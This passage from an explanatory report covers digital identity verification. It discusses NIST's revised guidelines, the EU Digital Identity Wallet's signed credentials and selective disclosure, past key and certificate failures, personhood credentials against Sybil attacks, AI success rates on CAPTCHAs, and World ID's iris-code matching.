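NIST first published the guidelines in 2004, and the previous edition dates from 2017. In that edition, level 1 required no identity proofing, so a service that wanted any proofing had to use level 2. The new level 1 gives lower-risk services a middle option. The new edition also added the fraud programme, the rules on injection and the use of applicant references.

The threat changed while NIST was revising the standard. NIST asked for suggestions in 2020, published drafts in 2022 and 2024, and received nearly 6,000 comments before it finished in July 2025. By then, OnlyFake had opened, become notorious and closed.

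### Who has to comply, and who checks

US federal agencies must follow the guidelines. Companies and other organisations, including private banks, can choose whether to follow them unless a contract or another rule requires it.

NIST sets no deadline for agencies, but Chopard, in *Kantara Initiative's Plans for 800-63 Revision 4*, cites a standing White House rule that gives them one year to implement NIST publications of this kind. NIST released the new edition on 1 August 2025, so under that rule agencies had until August 2026.

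Agencies assess their own risks and document their choices. Providers can ask an outside body such as Kantara to certify them. In March 2026, Kantara published criteria that assessors can use to check compliance with the new proofing rules, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Kantara later added criteria for authentication. NIST promised its own criteria for judging compliance, and in October 2026 announced a resource hub to help organisations implement the standard.

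Certificates under the 2017 edition remain valid, and providers that hold them can wait until their next assessment, held every three years, to switch to the new edition. A provider that passed the old assessment in February 2026 could advertise a valid certificate until early 2029 even if no one has assessed its defences against injected deepfakes. An agency choosing a provider needs to ask which edition the provider's certificate covers.

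## The European Digital Identity Wallet: credentials signed by the issuer

The European Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app that will let people in the EU prove who they are with data signed by the authority that issued it. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires every member state to offer one by 24 December 2026. The app can hold an identity card, a driving licence or an education record. Each is a cryptographic credential, so any change to the data invalidates the issuer's signature.

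Carla had to photograph her driving licence for the benefits agency because the licence has no chip to read. With a wallet, she could have sent signed data from her phone, and nobody would have had to decide whether a picture looked genuine.

### From the state to the phone to the bank

Suppose Marta lives in an EU country whose wallet works as the law intends, and she wants to open a bank account.

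1. She installs the app and proves her identity to the issuer, for instance by holding her identity card's chip against the phone and entering the card's PIN.
2. Protected hardware creates a pair of keys for her. The private key never leaves that hardware.
3. The issuer signs a set of facts about Marta together with her public key, and sends the result to her phone.
4. The bank asks the wallet for particular facts, such as her name and date of birth. It has to identify itself, because relying parties must register in their member state, according to EUR-Lex's *The establishment of the European Digital Identity Framework*, the EU's official summary of the law.
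5. The app shows Marta who is asking and for what. She approves with a PIN or fingerprint.
6. The phone sends the facts and the issuer's signature. It also signs a random number that the bank has just chosen, using Marta's private key.
7. The bank checks that the issuer is on an official list, that the issuer's signature fits the data, that nobody has revoked the credential, and that Marta's key signed the random number.

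Because each bank picks a new random number, a thief can't record Marta's reply to one bank and replay it to another. Only her key can sign the number, so a thief who copies all the files in her app still can't use them to open an account.

The protected hardware may be a chip in the phone or a security device in a data centre that the phone unlocks over the internet. Germany has chosen the data centre, and security researchers have objected.

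### Proving age without a birth date

A shop selling wine online needs to know that Marta is over 18, but it doesn't need her birthday, name or address. Showing only the necessary facts from a signed credential is called selective disclosure. The credential has to be designed for this, because removing anything from signed data normally breaks the signature.

To solve this, the issuer signs a list of digital fingerprints instead of the facts themselves. It computes each fingerprint from one fact and a long random number. Marta's phone stores the facts and the random numbers.

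| Fact on Marta's phone | What the issuer signs | What the wine shop receives |
|---|---|---|
| Her name | Fingerprint A | Fingerprint A |
| Her date of birth | Fingerprint B | Fingerprint B |
| "Over 18: yes" | Fingerprint C | Fingerprint C, the fact and its random number |

The shop computes the fingerprint of "over 18: yes" with the random number it received, and the result matches C on the signed list. It learns nothing from the other two fingerprints. If the fingerprints were made without random numbers, the shop could discover her birthday by trying every date, because a century has only about 36,500 and a computer can test them all in a fraction of a second.

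Two shops that compare records can still tell that they served the same person, because Marta's credential has the same signature and list of fingerprints every time. The issuer can reduce this problem by giving her a batch of single-use credentials with different random numbers and keys. But a shop and the issuer could still identify her if they worked together, because the issuer knows which credentials it made for whom.

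### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Marta has a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again, and Marta says whether he swapped them. If she couldn't see a difference, she would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers her friend is convinced that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which is red.

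Marta's phone would prove to the wine shop that it holds a credential signed by an issuer on the shop's list, that it controls the credential's key, and that the birth date in the credential is at least 18 years ago. The shop would receive neither the signature nor the fingerprints, so it would have nothing to compare with other shops or with the issuer. The proof uses unpredictable questions in place of the friend's swaps, and a phone can answer them only if all three claims are true.

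This is harder to build than selective disclosure, because the protected hardware in phones makes ordinary signatures, and proving that such a signature exists without showing it takes much more computation. Strong anonymity also makes abuse harder to spot. If an adult's phone answered age checks for a thousand teenagers, the shops couldn't tell that all the checks used the same credential.

### Why a perfect picture stops helping

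In IT Brew's *Is a mobile driver's license the answer to deepfake attacks?* (2026), Jeremy Grant, who coordinates the industry group Better Identity Coalition, said of American driving licences on phones: "One thing that GenAI can't spoof is possession of a private cryptographic key." The EU wallet also relies on possession of a private key.

An OnlyFake customer could have bought a flawless picture of a Dutch identity card, but a bank that asked for a wallet credential would not have accepted it. The man who opened accounts at ABN AMRO had copies of real people's documents. Those copies showed everything printed on the cards but did not contain the private key needed to present a wallet credential. Improving a fake picture also wouldn't help it pass a signature check, because the check doesn't score how genuine an image looks.

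### What a thief can still do

A thief who can get a real credential in Marta's name doesn't need to forge one. This can happen when a new user enrols in the wallet, the step covered by the French and German guidance on remote checks. If the issuer relies on a selfie and a photographed document, a thief whose deepfake fools that one issuer once gets a validly signed credential that every bank in Europe will accept. But an issuer can check identity far more thoroughly than each bank could, and it can cancel the credential everywhere at once.

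The European Commission did not publish rules for enrolment until April 2026. *9 months to the EUDI Wallet*, a review by Namirial, which sells identity services, argues that enrolling people securely and at scale will be the first real test of the rollout.

A thief can also go after Marta herself. A violent partner could force her to approve a request. A caller posing as her bank could persuade her to approve one, or to install a program that lets him control her phone. Security Point Break's *America's digital ID future is already here* (2026) lists PIN sharing, shared devices and remote-control scams among the likely weaknesses of digital identity. It also reports a concern that cheap wallet checks will move fraud from account opening, which people do rarely, to everyday transactions. If more services ask for the wallet, a thief who controls Marta's phone can use her wallet in more places.

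If Marta's phone is infected, protected hardware stops the malicious software from copying her private key, but the software might show her one request while asking the hardware to sign another. Jiska Classen of the University of Potsdam told a German parliamentary hearing that the wallet should run only on phones with a certified, separate security chip, as Leisegang (2026) reports in *Fachleute warnen vor Sicherheitsrisiken und Vertrauensverlust*. She also wanted clearer rules on who pays when someone misuses a hacked phone. Requiring the chip would make the wallet safer, but it would exclude people with cheaper or older phones.

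If Marta loses her phone, she has to enrol again, because nobody can copy the key from her old phone to a new one. A thief who pretends to be Marta and claims to have lost her phone faces the same check. Recovery is therefore only as secure as the weakest form of enrolment the issuer accepts.

Finally, the thief can avoid the wallet. It is voluntary, and people can keep using other electronic identification, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from RIA, Estonia's state information systems authority. A bank that still accepts photographed documents from people without a wallet will also accept them from forgers, who will choose that route. The wallet still helps a little. If half of the honest applicants stop sending photographs, the bank's software will wrongly refuse half as many people at the same setting. The bank can then use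 a stricter setting or examine each remaining photograph more closely.

### Estonia's weak keys, 2017

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public services, sign contracts and vote online. The card's chip holds private keys, much as the wallet's hardware does. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University found that software on Infineon chips generated weak RSA keys.

Infineon's software saved time by building each key from two prime numbers with a particular structure, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to search. The researchers discovered this by studying public keys, without taking a chip apart. They estimated that working out one private key of the length Estonia used would cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing.

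About 750,000 Estonian cards had the flaw. Breaking them all would have cost at least $15 billion, but an attacker might have needed to break only one, belonging to a minister or a company director. Laboratories had certified the chips as secure, just as auditors had passed eMudhra's key ceremony.

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but Estonia didn't hear about it until 30 August. Estonia announced the flaw within a week and closed its public directory of card keys, since an attacker needs the public key to find the private one. The chips could also make another kind of signature that the flaw didn't affect. Cardholders could switch to it over the internet or at a government office, without getting a new card. On the night of 3 November, nine weeks after the warning, the government suspended the certificates on all affected cards that owners hadn't updated. Owners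 had until the end of March 2018 to update the rest. Estonia found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The repair would have taken far longer if the state had needed to print and hand out 750,000 cards. Wallet issuers will need a similar way to replace keys remotely, in case people or AI systems find a weakness in the hardware or the mathematics.

### False COVID certificates with valid signatures, 2021

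The EU Digital COVID Certificate, introduced in July 2021, was a QR code containing a record of vaccination, testing or recovery, signed by a health authority. In late October 2021, codes made out to Adolf Hitler began circulating online, and official checking apps accepted them.

Many observers first suspected that someone had stolen the signing keys. The European Commission said the keys were safe and blamed people who had misused their access to national issuing systems. Security researchers also pointed to issuing pages that authorities had left open on the internet, reportedly including one in North Macedonia. If they were right, a visitor could get a valid signature on invented data without having the key. The DigiNotar intruder had also used signing keys without stealing them.

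People noticed the codes because the name was absurd. Nobody would have noticed a false certificate for an ordinary unvaccinated person. Police in several countries caught health workers who had sold false vaccination records.

Authorities blocked the known codes within days, but each country had to do it separately. Revoking the signing key would have been simpler, but would also have cancelled every genuine certificate signed with it. In March 2022, about five months after the incident, the EU adopted rules for exchanging lists of revoked certificates.

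Checkers were supposed to compare the name on a COVID certificate with an identity card, because no key tied the certificate to a phone and anyone could show a copy. The wallet's device key prevents this copying. It would not stop an official with access to the issuing system, or a stranger who found the system open, from entering a person who doesn't exist.

### Where the rollout stands in December 2026

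RIA explains that member states have 24 months to meet the legal requirement, counted from 24 December 2024, when the first detailed rules took effect. By early December 2026, no state had clearly met it in full.

Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that three states had delivered a wallet and that the other 24 would miss the deadline. The *EUDI Wallet Tracker*, kept by a company in the industry, also listed three wallets in production on 26 October, with eight more in public trials. It covers 37 jurisdictions, ten of them outside the EU. *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) adds that Romania has launched its app.

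| Country | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | App released for age and identity checks, without all the wallet's functions |
| Italy | App live, but full status pending |
| Romania | App launched |
| Poland | Existing identity app with nearly 10 million users; wallet functions promised by the end of 2026 |
| Sweden | First version due on a test platform in December |
| Germany | Launch planned for 2 January 2027, with the identity function only |
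| Latvia | Launch expected in the first half of 2027 |

The law requires the wallet to have a security certificate, so releasing an app isn't enough. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reported that, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency, no wallet had been deployed or certified in early 2026. The agency did not expect a security standard by the end of the year. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said practically no country would be on time.

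The states are only partly to blame. They have to follow 31 sets of detailed rules, by Namirial's count in the spring, and some rules arrived late. At a meeting on 6 May, Germany, France, Spain, Poland and others told the Commission that a new draft had "fundamental problems", according to minutes seen by the EU news site Euractiv. National experts had apparently received the text only at the meeting. Even so, a 2026 progress report from the Council of the EU found significant progress on only one of 42 digital policy recommendations, the wallet.

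Public services must accept the wallet where they require electronic identification. Larger companies that must use strong authentication by law or contract, such as banks, have another year, until December 2027. Until at least then, European banks do not have to offer a form of identification that is harder to forge than a photograph.

### The argument over Germany's wallet

Germany's parliament passed the law for its wallet, called d-you, on 15 October 2026. Leisegang (2026) reports in *Schwuppdiwupp, die digitale Brieftasche kommt* that selective disclosure, zero-knowledge proofs and pseudonymous logins will come later, with no date set for the logins. When the app launches, a German wine shop checking Marta's age could therefore learn much more about her.

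At the parliamentary hearing, Thomas Lohninger of the Austrian civil rights group epicenter.works said that Germany, unlike other EU states, wouldn't check whether a company needed the data it asked for. Lina Ehrig, from the federation of German consumer organisations, compared the likely result to cookie banners, where people click "accept" because they can't judge every request. Several experts wanted the regulator to review requests when companies register, so that a social network, for example, couldn't ask for home addresses.

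Parliament didn't add that review. The law restates that EU data protection rules already limit companies to the data they need. Parliament did let users keep their passport photo out of the wallet, although the government had planned to make the photo compulsory. Lohninger replied that nothing stops a company from treating people worse if they refuse to share it. Markus Reichel, who handles the subject for the governing Christian Democrats, admitted that the missing pseudonyms left a gap. A separate, non-binding resolution calls on the government to close that gap as soon as possible. The government says it is still waiting for some of the Commission's specifications.

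Security researchers also object to the signatures themselves. Germany's existing identity card sends data to the bank over a secure channel without signing each fact, and the bank trusts the data because of where it came from. If someone later steals the bank's records, nothing in them proves that the name and address are genuine. With a signed record, any buyer can check that the contents are genuine, which makes it more valuable to data traders. The thief still couldn't log in as Marta without her key, but the leaked data could include facts she can't change, such as her date of birth.

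Bianca Kastl, an IT security researcher, criticised the data centre hardware as a single point of failure. A break-in there could affect many people, whereas an attacker who broke into a phone would get at only one person's key. Torsten Lodderstedt of Common Codes, the company building d-you, told the hearing that the design gave the best balance of security, privacy and ease of use, and that France had chosen it too. The design lets people use the wallet even if their phones lack a certified chip. The added risk depends on how well the operator controls who can use the keys, and outsiders can't judge that yet.

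The schedule leaves little time to test the wallet before launch. In September, *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“* (Leisegang, 2026) reported that the developers had published the source code but no finished app for outsiders to test. The national cybersecurity agency expected to publish its security requirements at the end of the year, days before the launch. The government has indicated it might postpone the launch if serious risks remain.

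Privacy groups have similar complaints about the EU's own rules. According to GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, epicenter.works and the European digital rights network EDRi told the Commission in March 2026 that draft rules weakened the wallet's protection against tracking and made facial biometrics compulsory.

### Passport chips and American mobile licences

Passport chips have carried signed data for two decades. The wallet also holds signed data, but it lets people choose which facts to share and use them online without holding a booklet to the phone. A passport chip stores the name, birth date and passport number in a single block, so a traveller can't share one without the others. The chip also has no secret PIN, so someone who steals Marta's passport can read it using details printed inside, and a bank has to compare faces to tell the thief from Marta.

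Mobile driving licences in the United States work more like the European wallet. The state signs the data, a key ties it to the phone, and the holder can choose to share only some of it.

| | Passport chip | US mobile licence | EU wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties the data to the holder | The photo; many chips also have a key | A key on the phone | A key in the phone or a data centre |
| Can show age alone | No | Yes | Yes, once the state offers it |
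| Who has to accept it | Border authorities, in practice | Nobody, under any general federal rule | Public services, then banks and others from December 2027 |
| Use so far | Over a billion passports | Over 5 million licences by August 2025 | A few early apps |

The figure of five million comes from Biometric Update's *US pushes digital identity as cornerstone of crypto ambitions*. At least 20 states had moved to launch mobile licences or identity cards by September 2025 (Wilkinson, 2025). The federal government has been less consistent. An executive order in June 2025 withdrew earlier support for mobile licences, according to Biometric Update's *Digital identity integral to US crypto ambitions*.

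Support returned in 2026, partly because of deepfakes. Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Pete Sessions, both members of Congress, proposed the *Stop Identity Fraud and Theft Act 2026*, under which the Treasury would pay states to develop digital licences and similar credentials. The credentials would have to meet NIST's security standards, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Each state would have to spend at least 10% of its grant on helping people get the credentials, including any documents they need first. That could help someone like Ruth, whose licence had expired.

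The Treasury also plans to tell banks how to accept digital credentials under existing rules for identifying customers, according to Biometric Update's *US Treasury's crypto playbook puts digital identity at the center*. Banks may need this guidance more than the technology. In July 2026 NIST said that relying parties needed practical help before these credentials could spread, as Biometric Update's *NIST shifts focus from mobile driver's license technology to adoption* reports. Europe is trying to solve the same problem by requiring banks to accept the wallet, while the American proposals pay the issuers and let each bank decide whether to accept the credentials.

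## Personhood credentials: proving one is human without saying who

A personhood credential is a proposed digital credential that would let someone show an online service that they are a real person without revealing who they are. A forum that needs to stop one person from running a thousand accounts could use these credentials to hold each person to one. The credential is a form of proof of personhood, meaning evidence that an account belongs to a human, usually one who has no other account on that service.

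### One actor posing as many

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, studied networks in which strangers' computers store copies of one another's files. Keeping a file on five computers protects it only if the five have different owners, because an attacker who poses as all five can destroy every copy. Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave this trick its name.

A network can try to prevent it by making each newcomer do some work, such as solving a mathematical puzzle. Douceur proved that this has two weaknesses:

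- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as at least ρ members. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old phone, a machine a thousand times as powerful can pass as a thousand phones.
- If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can use the same machine for each test and create as many identities as he likes.

Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. But an authority helps only if it can tell whether it has already met someone, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure that it can.

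Douceur was writing about computers, whose power varies enormously. Human attention varies much less, since nobody can read and click as fast as a thousand people. A task that only a human could do would therefore put some limit on how many accounts one person could open. AI removes that limit if it can do the task too.

### Why puzzles no longer keep bots out

Websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to tell people from programs, for instance by asking visitors to read distorted letters or pick out pictures of animals. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved an animal-picking puzzle every time. Leading models solved a harder one, which involved swapping two pictures to complete a row, 80–90% of the time.

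Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle and got less even results. These are the average success rates of the three best:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles on a clean page | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| The same kinds on a cluttered page | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder versions of five kinds | 62% | 24% | 37% |
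| Eight kinds, with the solving process checked too | 24% | 45% | 26% |

In the last row, a correct answer counted only if the clicks and drags matched how a person would solve the puzzle. Checks like this still caught most attempts, but a bot that fails half the time can try again.

Liu and colleagues also designed 27 new kinds of puzzle, on which people scored 98.8% and the best model 5.9%. The gap is this wide partly because they kept only kinds that one fast model had failed more than 70% of the time. Newer models have come out since both studies, so the gap may already be smaller.

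Liu and colleagues argue that the cost of failed attempts would ruin an attacker. Testing GPT-5.2, the best model, did cost more than $3,000. But Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50 and solved about 3% of them, at less than 50 cents per success. A website would have to limit repeated attempts to make that approach impractical.

Even a puzzle that no AI could solve wouldn't prevent a Sybil attack. Bots can already send CAPTCHAs to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. A solved puzzle shows at most that a human helped for half a minute, and that person may have done the same for 500 other accounts.

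### One credential each, and a different name at every site

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (August 2024) proposed credentials that rely on AI's inability to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. The proposal requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that the holder appear at each website under a separate pseudonym. Nobody can link the pseudonyms through the credential, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

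Two of the three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose head, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, an existing proof-of-personhood system. Adler and colleagues disclose this and say they don't endorse any particular system.

Suppose a government agency issues the credentials, and Marta wants to join a forum and a marketplace.

1. She shows the agency her identity card. It checks that nobody has used that card to enrol before, and records that someone now has.
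2. Her phone creates a private key and a public key. The agency adds the public key to its list of valid keys. It doesn't need to record which key belongs to which card.
3. The forum asks for proof that she is a person. Her phone combines her private key with the forum's name to calculate a pseudonym, say 4F2A.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a private key matching some key on the agency's list. The proof doesn't show which one.
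5. The forum looks for 4F2A in its records, doesn't find it, and opens an account.
6. At the marketplace, the same calculation with a different site name gives a different pseudonym, say 91C7.

If Marta tries to open a second account at the forum, her phone can only produce 4F2A again, so the forum will recognise her. If the forum bans her, she can't come back under a new name.

| | Agency | Forum | Marketplace |
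|---|---|---|---|
| Her legal name | Sees it at enrolment | Doesn't learn it | Doesn't learn it |
| Her pseudonym | Doesn't learn either one | 4F2A | 91C7 |
| Where she uses the credential | Doesn't learn it | Knows only about its own site | Knows only about its own site |

The pseudonyms would also let a shop detect when one adult's phone was used to pass anonymous age checks for a thousand teenagers, because the shop would see the same pseudonym every time.

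The privacy guarantee covers only the credential. If Marta gives both sites the same email address, or both recognise her browser, they can still work out that she is the same person. The agency also has to be careful with details such as the time of enrolment, which could link her to her key.

### Limiting accounts instead of detecting AI

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but it doesn't show whether a person is typing. Someone with a credential could join a dating site and let an AI write all their messages. Adler and colleagues accept this limit because the harms they want to reduce depend mostly on scale. A swindler with one dating profile can deceive far fewer people than one with a thousand, and a false story spreads less easily if its author can't create fake accounts to repeat it.

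They give the example of a US government consultation on internet rules in 2017, which received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments. If three issuers had each given one credential per person, and the government had accepted one comment per credential, sending that many comments would have required the credentials of at least six million people.

With three issuers, a person could hold three credentials instead of one, which is a looser limit, but Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers. A single issuer could exclude someone from every website at once, and people who distrusted it would have no alternative. An issuer that gave out unlimited credentials would need to know very little about anyone, but its credentials would no longer stop one person from opening a thousand accounts.

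Personhood credentials wouldn't help much against impersonation. The people who faked Arup's video meeting were presumably human and could have held valid credentials. The employee needed to know whether the man giving orders was the chief financial officer, which a personhood credential doesn't show.

### Selling, lending and losing credentials

One of the main objections Adler and colleagues discuss is that people will sell their credentials, or lend them to "authentication farms" that sign up to websites and then hand the accounts to bots. They reply that a limit makes credentials scarce, so people lose more by giving one up. If people would sell for $20, an attacker would pay $200,000 for 10,000 accounts at a site that allowed one account per credential. That would put off most spammers, though perhaps not a government trying to influence an election.

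Short expiry dates would help, because a buyer would soon need the seller's cooperation again. They would also limit the damage when someone loses a phone. If the agency hasn't recorded which key is Marta's, it can't cancel the old one when she asks for a replacement, and she could sell her phone and claim she lost it. A new key gives her new pseudonyms, so a banned user could use the same story to return to the forum. The agency could prevent this by recording who has which key, but it would then hold more information about her.

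### Who controls the credentials, and who goes without

A dishonest issuer could also add invented people to its list, and websites couldn't tell, because the proof hides which key it comes from. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits, open-source software and oversight by several organisations. An auditor could at least check that the list has no more keys than the issuer has enrolment records. But audits missed serious problems at DigiNotar and eMudhra, and a website that accepts ten issuers is exposed to failures at the least careful one.

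About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues. If credentials depended on such documents, these people would be shut out of any site that required a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues want issuers that accept other kinds of evidence, and suggest that sites ask for a credential only for extra features, not for basic access.

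That second suggestion may not hold up if credentials become common. Adler and colleagues argue that once most honest owners verify their AI agents, people will become suspicious of unverified ones. Likewise, if most forum members have a credential, readers may dismiss anyone without one as a bot, and a dissident who is afraid to enrol will lose part of her audience even though the forum still lets her post. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but fear that without credentials, websites will respond to bots by demanding legal names, which would be worse for privacy.

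### Letting an AI agent act for someone

Marta may want an AI agent to sell her bicycle on the marketplace. A CAPTCHA is meant to block both her agent and a swindler's. With a personhood credential, her agent could show that it acts for a real person, and the marketplace could suspend her if the agent cheated and she did nothing about it.

A buyer could also send ten agents with very low offers to convince Marta that the bicycle is worth less than it is. If all ten had to use the buyer's one pseudonym, the marketplace could tell that the offers came from the same person.

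If an agent defrauds her, though, she can't learn from the pseudonym whom to sue. Adler and colleagues expect that some uses will need a fuller system for identifying agents and their owners. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) addresses how a person can authorise an agent in a way that others can verify. If a site wants to ban agents altogether, a member can still sign up honestly and hand the account to an agent afterwards, so the site would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours.

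### What 23 people thought of the idea

In October 2024, Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, for *Personhood Credentials* (2025). Each interview lasted about 90 minutes. Participants watched a video explaining the credentials, discussed six possible uses, sketched their own designs and answered a short survey.

Several participants were wary of a new technology whose risks they couldn't judge. One woman had heard of iris scanning but preferred email, because she knew what information she was giving away. Others saw fairness as a benefit. A participant who earned money from online surveys thought bots were taking her places, and a gamer was tired of playing against bots.

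Overall, participants trusted governments most as issuers, followed by non-profit organisations. Opinions were more divided about credentials for social media, where some people would accept a private company as the issuer and one objected that a government credential would add "another layer of surveillance". To stop people sharing or selling credentials, some participants wanted repeated face or fingerprint checks, which could require the issuer to keep the kind of data that others didn't want it to have.

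The results are better evidence about identity checks in general than about personhood credentials. Four of the six uses were banking, healthcare, government services and employment background checks, where the organisation usually has to know who the person is. One participant worried that sharing the credential with an employer might reveal too much about her, although the credential is designed to reveal only that she is a person.

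The sample was also small and unusually well educated. Of the participants, 87% had a degree and 65% had a background in technology, so the study provides little evidence about how people without identity papers or technical confidence would manage.

### Documents, acquaintances or a gathering

An issuer needs a way to tell whether it has already enrolled someone. Apart from biometrics, which compare a feature such as the iris with those of everyone enrolled earlier, there are three main approaches.

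| Evidence | What limits each person to one credential | How an attacker could get more |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | The state issues roughly one of each kind per person | Forge them, buy other people's or bribe an official |
| Vouching by acquaintances | Members vouch only for people they know | Join with others to vouch for invented people |
| Simultaneous events | Nobody can attend two at once | Pay others to attend |

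Documents are the easiest basis for a personhood credential, and Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that British Columbia was already issuing a similar one. The issuer would need to read the document's chip or see the document in person, because otherwise a customer of a site like OnlyFake could enrol a hundred invented people using photographs of fake documents.

Vouching doesn't depend on the state, but Douceur showed how it can fail. If a newcomer needs three people to vouch for them, three conspirators can admit as many invented people as they like. *SybilGuard* (Yu and colleagues, 2008) proposed limiting the damage by analysing the network of relationships. An attacker can easily connect his fake accounts to one another, but he has to persuade real people to connect with them. AI may weaken that defence if it can befriend many people online at once.

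BrightID, a real system of this kind, analyses members' connections to judge whether each is a distinct person. Ide and Sharma found reviews from users who struggled to make enough connections to qualify. One complained that people who lost their account without having set up a recovery method had to open a new one, which "defeats the purpose of the app". Honest users could therefore end up with duplicate accounts too.

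Testing everyone at the same time addresses Douceur's point about testing people one after another. Suppose a network has 1,000 honest members and a newcomer needs ten of them to vouch for him. If the members hold their tests at different times, one attacker can take a test with each group of ten under a different name and gain 100 identities. If they all hold the test at the same moment, he gains only one. In the in-person version, sometimes called a pseudonym party, people pass the test by being there.

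Idena, a blockchain network, holds its event online. Participants everywhere take the test at the same time and have a few minutes to pick out the sets of pictures that tell a meaningful story. Ide and Sharma found this difficult for new users. The test also depends on a human ability, so it has the same weakness as a CAPTCHA. If AI can understand the pictures, one person can use it to take a thousand tests at once.

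Organised abuse is a realistic threat to both systems, because each has an associated cryptocurrency that could make extra identities valuable. An organiser could pay real people to join BrightID or sit Idena's test, then take over their accounts. Ide and Sharma reviewed how easy the systems were to use, not how many accounts were controlled by someone else, so their findings don't show how well either system has resisted this abuse. Idena had only several thousand members in 2022, so even a good record wouldn't show that its method could protect a system with millions.

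## World ID: proof of personhood from iris scans

World ID is a proof-of-personhood credential that limits each person to one by comparing irises. To get one, a person visits an Orb, a metal sphere with cameras inside, made by Tools for Humanity. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Blania founded the company with a third partner. They launched the project in 2023 as Worldcoin and later renamed it World. In most countries, people who enrol also receive some of the project's cryptocurrency.

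Business Insider reported in late 2025 that about 17.5 million people had enrolled, less than 2% of the company's target of one billion. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World announced new or expanded integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and the investment firm VanEck in April 2026, and that it had struggled to get everyday internet users to sign up. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reported that tools for banks and AI agents followed in October.

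App downloads are a poor measure of enrolment. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that the app handles three types of proof, one of which, Proof of Human, still requires an Orb. A website that accepts World ID must therefore specify which proof it requires.

### From an eye to a credential

Suppose Marta wants a World ID.

1. Her phone creates a private key and a public key, and she goes to an Orb.
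2. The Orb photographs her eyes and face, and checks that she is a live person.
3. Its software converts each iris into a string of 12,800 ones and zeros, called an iris code. A second string, the mask, marks the parts that an eyelash or eyelid covered.
4. The Orb splits the codes into pieces and sends them to three organisations, which jointly compare her with everyone already enrolled.
5. If they find no match, they keep her pieces for future comparisons, and World adds her public key to its list of valid keys.

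Tools for Humanity says the Orb then deletes its data, leaving an encrypted copy on her phone.

When Marta later joins a forum, her phone proves that her key is on the list and supplies a pseudonym, as with any personhood credential. This step doesn't use her irises, and World never needs her name.

The issuer controls the camera, as with the kiosks that NIST requires at its highest level, so Marta can't inject a deepfake from her own laptop. To enrol twice, someone would have to fool the Orb's sensors, tamper with the Orb, or get past the comparison.

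### Comparing two scans

Two photographs of the same eye never produce identical codes, because the lighting, pupil size and angle vary. The software therefore measures the distance between two codes, which is the share of bits that differ, ignoring any bit that either mask excludes. If two ten-bit codes have two masked bits and differ in one of the other eight, the distance is 12.5%. Codes from different eyes usually differ in about half of their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. The software reports a match if the distance is below a set limit.

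A 12,800-bit code produces very few accidental matches, unlike an eight-bit one. But neighbouring bits tend to agree, so a code carries less information than the same number of independent bits would. John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented iris codes, estimated that his 2,048-bit version varied about as much as 249 independent coin tosses.

A tilted head rotates the iris in the picture. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind World's comparison system, describes trying each code at 31 slightly different angles and checking both eyes, which makes 62 comparisons with every enrolled person. The extra comparisons make it harder for Marta to enrol twice by tilting her head, but each one is also another chance for a stranger to match her by accident.

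### Splitting the codes among three organisations

People can change a stolen password but not their irises, so a breach of a central database of iris codes would be serious. World originally kept such a database, but in 2024 it began splitting the codes and said it had deleted the old collection.

To split a secret number, say 7, into three pieces, a computer picks two random numbers below 100, such as 52 and 81, then chooses a third, 74, so that the total, 207, ends in 07. Any one or two of the pieces reveal nothing about the 7. If three organisations each hold one piece of each of two secrets, each can add its own two pieces, and the three results are pieces of the secrets' sum. To multiply the secrets, the organisations also have to exchange random-looking messages. Comparing iris codes consists of many additions and multiplications, so the organisations can find out whether Marta's code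 matches anyone else's without ever assembling it.

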